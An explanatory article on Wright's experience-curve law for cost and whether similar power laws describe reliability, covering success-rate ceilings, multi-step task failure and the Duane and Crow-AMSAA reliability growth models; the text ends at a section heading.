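# Do experience curves for cost carry over to capability and reliability?

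## What does Wright's law say about cost?

Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, the unit cost of a manufactured good falls by about the same percentage each time the total number of units made so far doubles. Researchers first described this pattern in aircraft production in the 1930s and have since fitted it to ships, chemicals, memory chips, solar panels and many other products. Cost data can't establish whether a similar pattern holds for how well a product works (how often it succeeds, how often it breaks down, how often a person has to step in), but they do show what form such a law takes and how much evidence is needed to believe one.

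### The finding and the formula

Theodore Paul Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft maker, when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost against each airplane's sequence number and got a curve that dropped steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. He had little data, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. He attributed the decline in cost to workers growing more proficient, changes disrupting them less often, machine setup time being spread over more airplanes, and better tooling that let the firm use less skilled labour.

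The formula is

cost of a unit = (cost of the first unit) × (cumulative output)^−b

The exponent b sets how fast cost falls. Doubling output multiplies cost by 2^−b, whether output goes from 1 to 2 or from 50,000 to 100,000. The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^−b, is the learning rate. *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory & Diminishing Rates of Learning* (Hogan, 2020) reports that Wright found a learning rate of 20%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Cost analysts usually quote the percentage of cost that remains after a doubling, so their "80% curve" has a 20% learning rate.

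Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(cost) = log(cost of the first unit) − b × log(cumulative output), which is a straight line with slope −b. This is why the law is usually shown on a log-log plot. Equal distances on the plot represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 unit to 10 is as long as the step from 10,000 to 100,000.

Suppose the first unit costs 100 and the learning rate is 20%. The tenth unit then costs about 48, the hundredth 23 and the thousandth 11. The last figure follows because a thousandfold rise in cumulative output is just under ten doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.107. Unit cost falls by about 52 between the first and tenth units, but by only about 12 between the hundredth and thousandth. Halving the cost from any point requires cumulative output to reach between eight and nine times its level at that point.

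*Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) tied the learning rate to the share of the work that people do by hand. In airframe manufacture, about three-quarters of direct labour was assembly, and the 80% curve, a learning rate of 20%, was common. When labour was split equally between assembly and machine work, the curve was about 85%. When three-quarters was machine work, it was about 90%, a learning rate of about 10%. Hirschmann reasoned that people do the learning, so an operation with fewer people has less capacity for learning.

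Wright's claim was also narrower than many later uses of it. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only the better manufacture of a fixed design and left out improvement from new designs. According to Hirschmann, the curve essentially starts again when the model changes, with labour per unit back near its level for the first item of the previous model. The restriction to a fixed design matters for performance because redesign is an obvious way to make a machine work better.

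### The latest unit and the average unit

The same formula can describe two kinds of unit cost. Wright applied it to the average cost of all the units made so far. In the 1940s J. R. Crawford, writing for the aircraft maker Lockheed, applied it to the cost of the latest unit alone. *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* (Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) describes Crawford's version as more common among American defence cost analysts. Wright's version also remains in official guidance. In an example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, if the first 10 units on a 90% curve cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81.

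In Hogan's example, the first unit needs 100 hours of labour and the curve is 80%. If the curve describes the latest unit, the second unit takes 80 hours. If it describes the average, the two units together take 160 hours, so the second takes 60. For the first eight units, Management And Accounting Web gives a total of 409.6 hours on Wright's version, which uses the average, and 534.6 on Crawford's, which uses the latest unit.

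If the average cost of x units is the first unit's cost times x^−b, their total cost is the first unit's cost times x^(1−b), and each further unit adds roughly (1 − b) times the current average. At a 20% learning rate, the latest unit therefore costs about 68% of the average once output is large. Both then fall by about 20% with each doubling of output, but using the average as the current cost overstates it by nearly half. Similarly, an improving machine's average failure rate since the start of testing overstates its current failure rate.

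### How well the law has held for costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the broadest early test of Wright's law. It compared six formulas using yearly records of cost and production for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. The comparison used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output, came close behind, because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two formulas' predictions nearly the same.

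In the same comparison, a formula that used only annual output, and so captured economies of scale but not the effect of past production, did worse over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that learning contributes something beyond scale. Forecast errors also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula matters less than which product is being forecast.

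In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise on 51 products and technologies with a different statistical model, in which yearly shocks accumulate and can permanently move costs away from the fitted line. Wright's law again predicted costs only slightly better than the time trend, even though the test used actual future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The fitted exponents varied widely: 0.07 for wind turbines (a learning rate of about 5%), 0.21 for primary aluminium (13%), 0.38 for solar modules (23%) and 0.68 for DRAM memory chips (38%).

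The highest exponents, above 2.5, are for milk and automobiles, the two series in which Lafond and colleagues used a measure of performance instead of cost. Output of both products grew very slowly, and the method of estimating production before the records begin inflates the exponent when output grows slowly. These exponents are therefore not evidence that performance improves faster than cost.

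Lafond and colleagues warn that their data do not represent products at large, because they come from experience curves already in the literature, and that many of the series record prices because true costs were unavailable. They also started from technologies with a significant rate of improvement, so products whose costs stood still had little chance of being included. The results show that Wright's law describes falling costs tolerably well, but they are much weaker evidence of how often costs fall.

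Ahern and colleagues more recently tested the law in aircraft manufacturing, where it began. They fitted curves to 68 US Air Force aircraft programmes, covering 540 production lots, to see whether adding the production rate to cumulative output in the formula reduced its error. A higher rate spreads a lot's fixed costs over more aircraft, but the saving does not carry over to the next lot. Adding the rate cut the median percentage error by 10% on average, with a confidence interval from 1% to 19%.

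That support is weaker than it looks, because Ahern and colleagues measured the errors on the same lots they had used to fit the curves, and a formula with an extra parameter will nearly always fit such data better. Some programmes may have had as few as four lots. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that also combined cumulative and annual output. It forecast worse than plain Wright's law over long horizons, and they suspected overfitting. Production rate may well affect the cost of aircraft, but Ahern and colleagues' comparison does not show that including it would improve a forecast.

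### Does cost fall without limit?

The line fitted under Wright's law falls toward zero and never levels off at a positive cost. The cost of a real product may level off, because each unit takes materials and energy to make, and practice at assembling it need not make either cheaper. Cost may therefore have a lower limit, just as a success rate has an upper limit of 100%.

Suppose that 20 of the first unit's cost of 100 goes on materials and energy and never changes, while the other 80 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. After a thousandfold rise in output, the unit costs about 29, where the plain formula gives 11. After another thousandfold rise, it costs about 21, where the formula gives about 1. The 20 is a floor that more experience of the same kind does not remove. On a log-log plot, the points start near a straight line and then bend toward the horizontal. The first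 doubling cuts total cost by 16% and the tenth by only 7%, so someone who fitted a line to the early units would see little sign of the flattening.

Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle suggests that the labour needed to build a product can fall much faster than its total cost. Mishina reports that the five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of almost 90%, and a simple fit to the monthly record gives an exponent of 0.47, or 28% fewer hours per doubling. Yet the price the government paid fell only about 40%, from $242,200 for the first of the production models to $144,824 for the last. Mishina notes that materials dominate the total cost of an airplane. The comparison is rough, since price is not the same as cost and the later aircraft were better.

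Direct evidence of flattening is mixed. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) asked whether the straight line described airframe costs accurately, and Hogan counts both Asher and Wright among those who found that learning slows or stops. Hogan then examined 169 items of American military equipment. A curve whose exponent shrinks as output grows fitted them better than the traditional one, though it had the advantage of an extra parameter. Learning slowed for some of the items, but the slowing was not pervasive.

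An apparent floor can also be temporary. Hirschmann plotted the labour that a refinery spent on maintenance and shutdowns from 1949 to 1956, and by the end the points seemed to be levelling off. The figure for 1958 was back on the old trend. Material costs can fall too. Aluminium has its own experience curve, and Hirschmann cites an estimate that by 1955 a catalytic cracking plant (a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels) needed a third of the steel that the original 1942 design would have needed for the same capacity. That saving came from better design, and building the 1942 design repeatedly would not have produced it.

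Neither cost nor a machine's failure rate can fall below zero, and either may stop falling well above it. Cost and reliability therefore differ less than "unbounded against bounded" suggests. Unlike cost, however, some measures of performance have an upper limit.

### The measures of performance

Several quantities go under the names of capability and reliability, and they behave differently enough to need separate definitions.

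| Measure | Definition | Example | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempts that succeed | A robot arm picks up 95 parts in 100 tries: 0.95 | 0 to 1 |
| Error rate | One minus the success rate | The same arm misses 5 in 100: 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| Failure rate | Failures per unit of use | A pump breaks down 4 times in 2,000 hours: 0.002 per hour | 0 upward, no ceiling |
| Mean time between failures (MTBF) | Inverse of the failure rate | The same pump runs 500 hours per breakdown | 0 upward, no ceiling |
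| Intervention rate | Human takeovers or corrections per unit of use | A safety driver takes the wheel 5 times in 10,000 miles: 0.5 per 1,000 miles | 0 upward, no ceiling |

Failure rate is the measure most like cost. It cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit, so Wright's formula applies unchanged, and its reciprocal, mean time between failures (MTBF), rises as the same power of experience. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so it cannot follow a rising power law indefinitely, and researchers usually work with the error rate or another transformed measure instead. The intervention rate (disengagements, in the case of test vehicles) has the same range as the failure rate, but it also depends on a person's judgment, since a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car.

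## Can a measure with a ceiling follow a power law?

A success rate can follow a rising power law only until it reaches 100%. Suppose a robot arm picks up 80% of the parts it reaches for, and 84% once its cumulative experience has doubled. The success rate has grown by a factor of 1.05. If every doubling multiplied it by 1.05, the fifth doubling overall would take it to 102%. A machine that starts out succeeding once in a thousand attempts could follow such a law for a long time, but one that already works most of the time could follow it for only a few doublings.

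The arm's error rate fell by one-fifth, from 20% to 16%, over the same doubling. An error rate can keep falling by one-fifth with every doubling because it approaches zero without reaching it. Wright's formula therefore fits it unchanged, with error in place of cost and an exponent b of 0.32.

### From 80% to 99.9%

To reach 99%, the arm must cut its error rate from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20. Each doubling of experience divides the error by 1.25, so it needs log(20) / log(1.25), or about 13.4 doublings. That is about 11,000 times its starting experience. Reaching 99.9% takes about 23.7 doublings, or about 14 million times its starting experience. If the arm had needed 1,000 attempts to reach 80%, it would reach 99% after about 11 million attempts and 99.9% after about 14 billion.

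| Doublings | Experience (start = 1) | Error rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 32 | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 13.4 | 11,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.23% | 99.77% |
| 23.7 | 14 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Each doubling cuts the error rate by a fifth, but the first adds four percentage points to the success rate and the eleventh adds less than half a point. On an ordinary graph, the success curve looks flat from about the tenth doubling on, so an observer could easily conclude that the arm had stopped learning even though its error rate is still falling. Going from 99% to 99.9% success means the arm drops one part in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

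Small tests make improvement near the ceiling even harder to see. In a trial of 100 attempts, an arm with a true success rate of 99.9% has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes. An arm at 99% has about a 37% chance of doing the same, so a single trial may not distinguish them.

These multiples depend heavily on the learning rate. If error halved with each doubling of experience, reaching 99% would take 20 times the starting experience and reaching 99.9% would take 200 times. At a learning rate of 10%, reaching 99% alone would take about 360 million times. The slower rate is realistic. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving a language model's error takes roughly 90 times the training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). This means error falls by about 10% per doubling, although the doubling is of compute rather than experience.

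### Floors, and the trouble near zero

Error can have a floor, just as cost can, and a more general formula includes it:

error = floor + A × n^−b

Here n is cumulative experience and A is the removable part of the error at n = 1. In *Improving Quality Through the Concept of Learning Curves*, Compton, Dunlap and Heim (1992) proposed curves with a limiting value for factory quality, and tried power-law, exponential and linear versions. Defects fall toward the limit, while yield, the share of output that is good, rises toward it. In the power-law version, the gap to the limit shrinks as a power of output in both cases, so yield and defect rate follow the same law. For about a dozen products, two of the three versions generally fitted almost equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

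If the arm's error rate has a floor of 0.5%, and the other 19.5 points fall by a fifth with each doubling of experience, reaching 99% success takes about 88,000 times the starting experience instead of 11,000, and no amount of experience gets the arm to 99.9%. As with cost, the floor barely shows in the early record. After five doublings, the success rate is 93.1% with the floor and 93.4% without it, and telling those apart with any confidence would take more than 20,000 test attempts.

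The formula also fails at the other end. As n approaches zero, n^−b grows without limit, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If the arm's error rate is 20% at its 1,000th attempt, the plain curve gives 100% at about the seventh attempt and 185% at the first. Costs have no upper limit, so Wright never had to deal with this problem.

One remedy is to fit the curve only to later data. Compton and colleagues state even the cost version only "for large N". Another remedy is to replace n with n + n₀, where n₀ is a head start, such as what the designers learned from an earlier model. The error rate then begins at a finite value. On a log-log plot, the curve is nearly flat at first and bends down into a straight line once n is much larger than n₀, so a slow start does not by itself rule out a power law.

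### Nines, time between failures, and odds

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For a success rate p, the count is −log₁₀(1 − p), which makes 80% worth 0.7 of a nine. If error follows a power law with no floor, each extra nine requires multiplying total experience by the same factor. For the arm, that factor is nearly 1,300, or a little over ten doublings. A fleet that doubled its total experience every year would gain a nine about once a decade. One machine working at a steady pace would need nearly 1,300 times as long as it had already worked.

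Mean time between failures (MTBF) is another measure without a ceiling. If the arm makes 60 attempts an hour, it runs for an average of 5 minutes between failures at an 80% success rate, 100 minutes at 99% and almost 17 hours at 99.9%. MTBF grows by 25% with each doubling of experience. But if the error rate can't fall below 0.5%, MTBF levels off at 200 attempts, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Odds, p/(1 − p), are the ratio of successes to failures. They are 4 at 80%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%, so near the top they are almost the same as attempts per failure. At low experience, a power law for the odds gives more sensible values than the error formula, because the odds and the success rate are both zero at n = 0. As the odds grow, the success rate approaches 100% without passing it. If the arm's odds rose by 25% per doubling from their starting value of 4, it would need one more doubling to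 reach 99% than under the error formula, or about 21,000 times the starting experience instead of 11,000. The two formulas have the same slope near the ceiling, so only data from well below it can show which is right.

Games are a case where odds are the natural measure. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Strength has no upper limit in a game without draws, even though a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments on the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which the strength of programs grew as a power of training compute. The programs' win rates against a fixed opponent would level off near 100%.

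The logarithm of the odds stretches both ends of the scale. Marchetti and Nakicenovic used it in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979) to plot the market shares of wood, coal, oil and other energy sources. A share that rises over time along a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, becomes a straight line on this scale. They warned that the scale makes the top and bottom of a graph very sensitive. The distance from 98% to 99% is the same as from 50% to 67%, so a one-point measurement error near the top can look like a real change in trend.

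### A ceiling set by physics

Thermal efficiency is the share of an engine's heat that it turns into useful work. Its ceiling, the Carnot limit, is 1 − (temperature of the surroundings / temperature of the heat source), with both temperatures in kelvin. With surroundings at 25°C, the limit is about 80% for steam at 1,200°C and about 24% for steam at 120°C.

The choice of ceiling affects how much progress appears to remain. In MIT News, the physicist Robert Jaffe gives the example of an engine that is 35% efficient. If its limit is 50%, further work may not be feasible, but a limit of 80% leaves plenty of room to improve. Expressed like a success rate, the engine's efficiency is 70% of the limit in the first case and 44% in the second. On an S-curve, the engine would be well onto the flattening part with the lower limit and close to the steepest point with the higher one.

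Ausubel and Marchetti's *Elektron* plots the efficiency of engines and lamps over time on a log-odds scale. Steam engines took three hundred years to go from 1% efficiency in 1700 to about half of their apparent limit. Ausubel and Marchetti put the thermodynamic limit for electric generation at 100% and speculate that efficiency might reach 99% over the next three hundred years. That figure follows from the symmetry of the scale. Because 50% is as far from 1% as it is from 99%, a straight-line trend takes equally long to cover each distance. Assuming a lower ceiling would give a different forecast from the same data.

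Their plot also shows successive designs by calendar year, so it doesn't test whether efficiency follows cumulative output. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* separates improvement within a type of engine, which it attributes partly to learning by doing, from the switch to a better type. The best diesel engines are nearly twice as efficient as the best steam engines, and combined-cycle power plants, which use a gas turbine, exceed 60% efficiency. A new type can also raise the ceiling, because an engine that runs hotter has a higher Carnot limit.

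Broader studies of technical performance have found steady growth over time, but most did not test performance against units built. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) examined 28 technologies and found that an exponential trend in time fitted performance well in all of them. A power law in the number of patents, used as a proxy for effort, fitted equally well in fewer than half. They concluded that a time trend better describes a succession of designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory. But patents are a loose proxy for experience, so the poor fits do not rule out a power law in cumulative output.

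*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports annual rates of improvement from 3% to 65%, on measures such as energy density, which is not capped at 100%. These results carry over badly to measures with a ceiling. An engine that was 35% efficient would pass 100% in about 35 years if it improved by even 3% a year.

A plateau doesn't prove that a technology has reached its ceiling. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts counted 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus, many of them decades long, across eleven series of technical performance. Many of the plateaus must have ended for eleven series to contain 23 periods of progress. AI Impacts identified the periods and plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, so the counts are rough.

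### When every step must succeed

Many tasks fail if any one of their steps fails. If a task has k steps, each with an error rate of e, and the errors are independent, then the success rate for the whole task is

p = (1 − e)^k

In this example, one pick by the arm is one step, and its error rate starts at 20% and falls by a fifth with each doubling. The table gives the success rate for one pick and for jobs that need 10 or 100 picks in a row without a mistake.

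| Doublings | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 80% | 11% |
| 15 | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 98% | 79% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 93% |
| 30 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |

The error per step falls at a constant rate per doubling throughout, but the success rate on the 100-step job stays low for the first five doublings, rises by nearly 80 percentage points over the next fifteen, and then levels off. Someone who measured only finished jobs might wrongly infer a breakthrough in the middle of the record and a slowdown in progress at the end.

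When e is small, p is close to exp(−k × e). Substituting the power law for e gives p = exp(−k × A × n^−b), which is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of experience. Fogelson and colleagues derive the same curve for language models by assuming that every token in an answer must be right, where tokens are the word fragments a model produces one at a time. They offer this as a reason why benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. Close to the ceiling, the error for the whole job is roughly k × e, so it follows a power law with the same exponent as e. A job ten times as long then has ten times the error and needs about ten more doublings of experience to reach the same success rate.

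The formula also gives the length of job that a machine can complete at a fixed success rate. For a 50% chance of success, an error rate of 1% per step allows 69 steps and a rate of 0.1% allows 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in step accuracy makes the feasible job ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that when step accuracy is already high, small gains in it can make much longer tasks possible.

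All this assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that language models' accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks, and notes that the models may correct their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) allows a rough check, because it measured the length of task, in human working time, that AI models complete at different success rates. With a constant failure rate per minute of work, the length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%. The measured length was between a quarter and a sixth. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which could account for much of the gap, but the simple formula would still have overstated the length of task the models could do reliably.

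### From reliability to cost

Some kinds of unreliability are already a cost. The labour that a machine needs for interventions is

labour cost per hour = interventions per hour × labour time per intervention × wage

If the time per intervention and the wage stay fixed, labour cost is proportional to the intervention rate. A power law in one then implies a power law in the other with the same exponent, so a firm's wage records could serve as evidence on reliability.

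If a warehouse robot needs 10 interventions an hour, and each takes 3 minutes of work at a wage of $30 an hour, the interventions cost $15 per robot-hour. At one intervention an hour, they cost $1.50 if handling time stays the same. But the easy problems may disappear first. If those that remain take 12 minutes each, the cost is $6, so reliability has improved tenfold while cost has fallen by a factor of 2.5. If the intervention rate fell by 20% with each doubling of experience, the cost would fall by only about 8.5% per doubling.

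The link disappears when a worker has to be present whether or not anything goes wrong. A safety driver who sits in a test vehicle all day earns the same whether they intervene once or twenty times. Costs therefore stay level as the vehicle improves, then drop at once when the company removes the driver.

Cost per success is even less informative. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the machine simply retries after a failure, the average cost of a success is c/p. With attempts at $1 each, a success costs $1.25 at 80% reliability, $1.01 at 99% and just over $1.00 at 99.9%. Near the ceiling, a tenfold cut in failures, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the cost by less than 1%. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that unit cost is a crude measure of progress because what a unit does can change over time, and a change in reliability is one example.

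Cheap retries can make up for limited reliability when failures are detected in time. If the robot arm can detect that it has dropped a part, three tries at 80% give a 99.2% chance of success and take 1.24 tries on average. Spending more on retries does not help when nobody can detect the failure in time or when the first mistake does the damage. The research organisation METR (2026) makes the related point that AI models can be compared by the spending each needs to reach a fixed score, but that no amount of spending is enough for a model that cannot reach it. The price of 80% reliability can therefore fall for years while 99.9% remains unavailable at any price.

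The picture changes when failures themselves are expensive. If each one causes a loss of L on top of the cost of the attempt, the average cost of a success becomes

c/p + L × (1 − p)/p

If each attempt costs $1 and each failure loses $1,000, a success costs about $251 at an 80% success rate, $11.11 at 99%, $2.00 at 99.9% and $1.10 at 99.99%. While losses make up most of the cost, the cost falls almost in proportion to the error rate, so if the error rate follows a power law, the cost does too. Below an error rate of about one in 1,000, most of the cost is the attempt itself, and the cost curve flattens even though the error rate may still be falling just as fast.

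## Do failure rates fall as a power law when machines are tested and fixed?

Engineers developing a new machine usually run prototypes until something breaks, find the cause, change the design and run them again. The failure rate tends to fall as test hours add up, and since the 1960s engineers have described this with a power law of the same form as Wright's law. This power law is the closest established counterpart of the experience curve for cost. Many test records fit it, but the usual way of plotting them can give a nearly straight line even for a machine that has stopped improving.

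### Duane's straight line

In American defence programmes the cycle is called "test, analyze, and fix". The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of the Defense Department's methods, describes the steps. Engineers run the whole system and trace each failure to its root cause. They then change the part, software, manufacturing process or maintenance procedure responsible, and test again to check that the fix works and has not introduced new faults. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the early rounds usually bring the largest gains.

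The power law comes from Duane (1964) at General Electric, whose *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* reported that several quite different machines had improved at "remarkably similar rates" during development. His data covered five types of system, including hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to *Reliability Growth Models* in the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems. For each type, Duane divided the failures so far by the test hours so far and plotted the result against the test hours on logarithmic axes, and the points fell close to a straight line.

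If T is the total number of test hours, the line corresponds to three formulas:

total failures = N(T) = K × T^(1−b)

average failure rate so far = N(T) / T = K × T^−b

current failure rate = (1 − b) × K × T^−b

Dividing the first formula by T gives the second. Differentiating the first gives the third, the rate at which failures arrive at hour T. The constant K sets the height of the line. If b is zero, failures arrive at a constant rate and the machine is not improving.

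Duane's line shows the average failure rate over all testing so far, as Wright's original curve showed average cost over all units so far. The current failure rate is therefore lower, at 1 − b times the plotted rate, and the current MTBF is the average MTBF divided by 1 − b.

Suppose b is 0.4 and a prototype fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing. Its average MTBF is 50 hours and its current MTBF is 50/0.6, or about 83 hours. Ten times as many hours multiply total failures by 10^0.6, or about 4, so the prototype will have failed about 80 times by 10,000 hours. Its average MTBF is then about 126 hours and its current MTBF about 209. Every tenfold increase in test hours multiplies both by about 2.5, so reaching a current MTBF of 526 hours would take 100,000 hours of testing in total.

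Engineers often plot mean time between failures (MTBF) instead of the failure rate, so that improvement slopes upward. *Duane plots*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with eight failures in 1,500 hours. The first failure comes at 33 hours, so the average MTBF is 33 hours at that point. It is 38 hours by the second failure, at 76 hours, and 187 by the eighth, at 1,499 hours. NIST estimates the slope at 0.437, which puts the current MTBF at 333 hours.

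### How steep is the line?

NIST gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the slopes of "virtually all" reliability improvement tests, which means the failure rate falls by about 19% to 34% with each doubling of test time. Lafond and colleagues fitted learning rates for cost ranging from about 5% for wind turbines to 38% for memory chips. Failure rates under test therefore fall about as fast per doubling as the costs of the faster-improving products.

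One prototype running day and night goes from 1,000 to 2,000 test hours in six weeks, while a factory may need years to double its cumulative output. Duane's curve also depends on changing the design, whereas Wright's assumed a fixed one. But only small changes keep a machine on the same line. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems warns that a major redesign to some extent creates new equipment, so engineers have to restart the plot from a new point, as with the cost curve.

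The slopes listed in later references vary more than Duane's "remarkably similar" implies. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* gives 0.35 for an afterburning turbojet, 0.38 for an aircraft generator, 0.46 for a rocket engine and 0.60 for a complex hydromechanical system. Over a tenfold increase in test time, a slope of 0.35 multiplies MTBF by 2.2 and a slope of 0.60 multiplies it by 4.

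Engineers commonly read the slope as a measure of effort. In the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, a slope of 0.1 represents a programme that pays little attention to reliability, and 0.6 represents a vigorous one that fixes faults quickly and has active support from management. The manual recommends using 0.4 for planning when no better estimate is available.

In *Reliability Growth Prediction* (1986), a study for the US Air Force, Oates, Gibson and McLain fitted Duane's power law to 31 test records of aircraft electronics such as radar and navigation units. Only 13 of the slopes fell within the standard range of 0.3 to 0.6. Nine were negative, meaning that failures became more frequent. Nearly all the negative slopes came from records with few failures or from poor fits, and excluding all such records brings the results much closer to the standard range. But a range based only on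 tests that fit the law well can't show how often the law holds.

Oates and colleagues then tried to explain the differences in slope by the complexity and maturity of the equipment and by features of the test programme. No combination of these accounted for more than half of the variation, but the time of the first failure and the length of the test together accounted for more than 87%. The timing of the first failure is partly luck, and a very early one starts the plot low and makes the rise look steep. The slope may still partly reflect the programme, since among records with a reasonable fit it averaged about 0.5 in tests designed to provoke failures and 0.35 in tests that simulated ordinary missions.

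### Crow's statistical version

In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. It treats failures as random events whose expected number follows N(T) = K × T^(1−b). The number of failures in any stretch of testing varies around the expected number according to the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. Statisticians call this a nonhomogeneous Poisson process because the failure rate changes over time.

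The expected curve is the same as Duane's, but the model lets engineers calculate how uncertain the slope is and check whether an apparent improvement could be due to chance. Both are hard to do from a line drawn through Duane's points, because each point includes all the failures counted in earlier ones. The points are therefore far from independent and look smoother than the underlying record.

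Crow's model uses the failure times directly. For r failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on, in a test that ends at a fixed time T, the estimate that NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* recommends is

b = 1 − (r − 1) / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tᵣ)]

An early failure makes its logarithm large, which raises the estimate of b. In NIST's worked example, failures occurred at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours, and the test ended at 1,500. NIST estimates b at 0.52 and the MTBF at the end of the test at 310 hours. It reports that trend tests confirmed the improvement.

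Estimates from ten failures are imprecise. The 80% confidence interval for the final MTBF runs from 158 to 549 hours. The same calculation for b gives an interval from about 0.24 to 0.67, which is wider than the whole range NIST calls typical. Both intervals assume that the power law is the right curve.

The machine may have improved throughout the test and reached an MTBF of 310 hours, or it may have stopped improving in its second day of running. The failure record is consistent with both. Three of the ten failures came in the first 43 hours. The other seven are spread almost evenly over the rest of the test, with four in the first half of that period and three in the second. A constant MTBF of about 208 hours after hour 43 would explain them well.

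### An early burst of failures

The second possibility is a general problem for Duane's plot. Suppose a machine fails ten times in its first 100 hours and then never again. From then on, its average failure rate after T hours is 10/T, which halves with every doubling of test time and falls along a straight line with a slope of −1 on the plot. The average falls even though the machine is no longer improving, because the same ten failures are spread over a longer time.

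In practice some failures continue, and the line is less steep. Oates and colleagues worked through an example with five failures in the first 100 hours and one every 100 hours after that. The true MTBF stays at 100 hours after hour 100, but the average MTBF since the start of testing climbs from 20 hours to 71 by hour 1,000. They put the slope of the resulting line at 0.43, but an ordinary least-squares fit to their ten points gives 0.54 and accounts for 98% of the variation. By NIST's rule of thumb, a slope of 0.54 would suggest a test programme close to the best that engineers achieve.

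The usual correction then makes the error worse. Dividing 71 by 1 − 0.54 gives a current MTBF of about 155 hours, which is about 50% higher than the true figure. The correction is right for a machine that follows the power law, but it overstates the MTBF of one that has stopped improving.

Real records can have the same shape. One unit in the Air Force data failed 15 times in about 2,500 hours, and its average MTBF rose from 5 hours to 167. Duane's line fitted the record almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.59. But the first seven failures, all within 219 hours, came from a single design defect, so a log of failures and their causes describes that unit better than any slope does.

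Oates and colleagues also found that most fixes came too late to have much effect on the machines being tested. Manufacturers were under pressure to finish testing within months, so they repaired failed units and resumed testing while they looked for the cause. They changed the design hundreds of test hours later at best, and often not until production. Much of the measured growth in reliability must therefore have had another source. A likely one is burn-in, in which the weakest parts fail first and are replaced with ordinary spares, which are probably better. Burn-in makes the tested units more reliable, but new units may contain the same proportion of weak parts.

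Counting the failures in each stretch of testing avoids the averaging. The table below gives these counts for the earlier example of 20 failures by 1,000 hours and about 80 by 10,000. One column assumes Duane's power law with b = 0.4. The other assumes the machine stops improving at hour 1,000 and then fails at a constant rate that gives the same total by hour 10,000.

| Test hours | Expected failures, power law | Expected failures, constant rate after 1,000 hours |
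|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| Total | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Current MTBF at 10,000 hours | 209 hours | 151 hours |

The columns differ so little that a single test with 80 failures often wouldn't show which history was true, since a count that averages 27 commonly varies by about five in either direction. Most of the records engineers use have far fewer failures. But the forecasts differ greatly. By 100,000 hours, the power law gives a current MTBF of 526 hours, while the other history still gives 151.

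### Fourteen records re-examined

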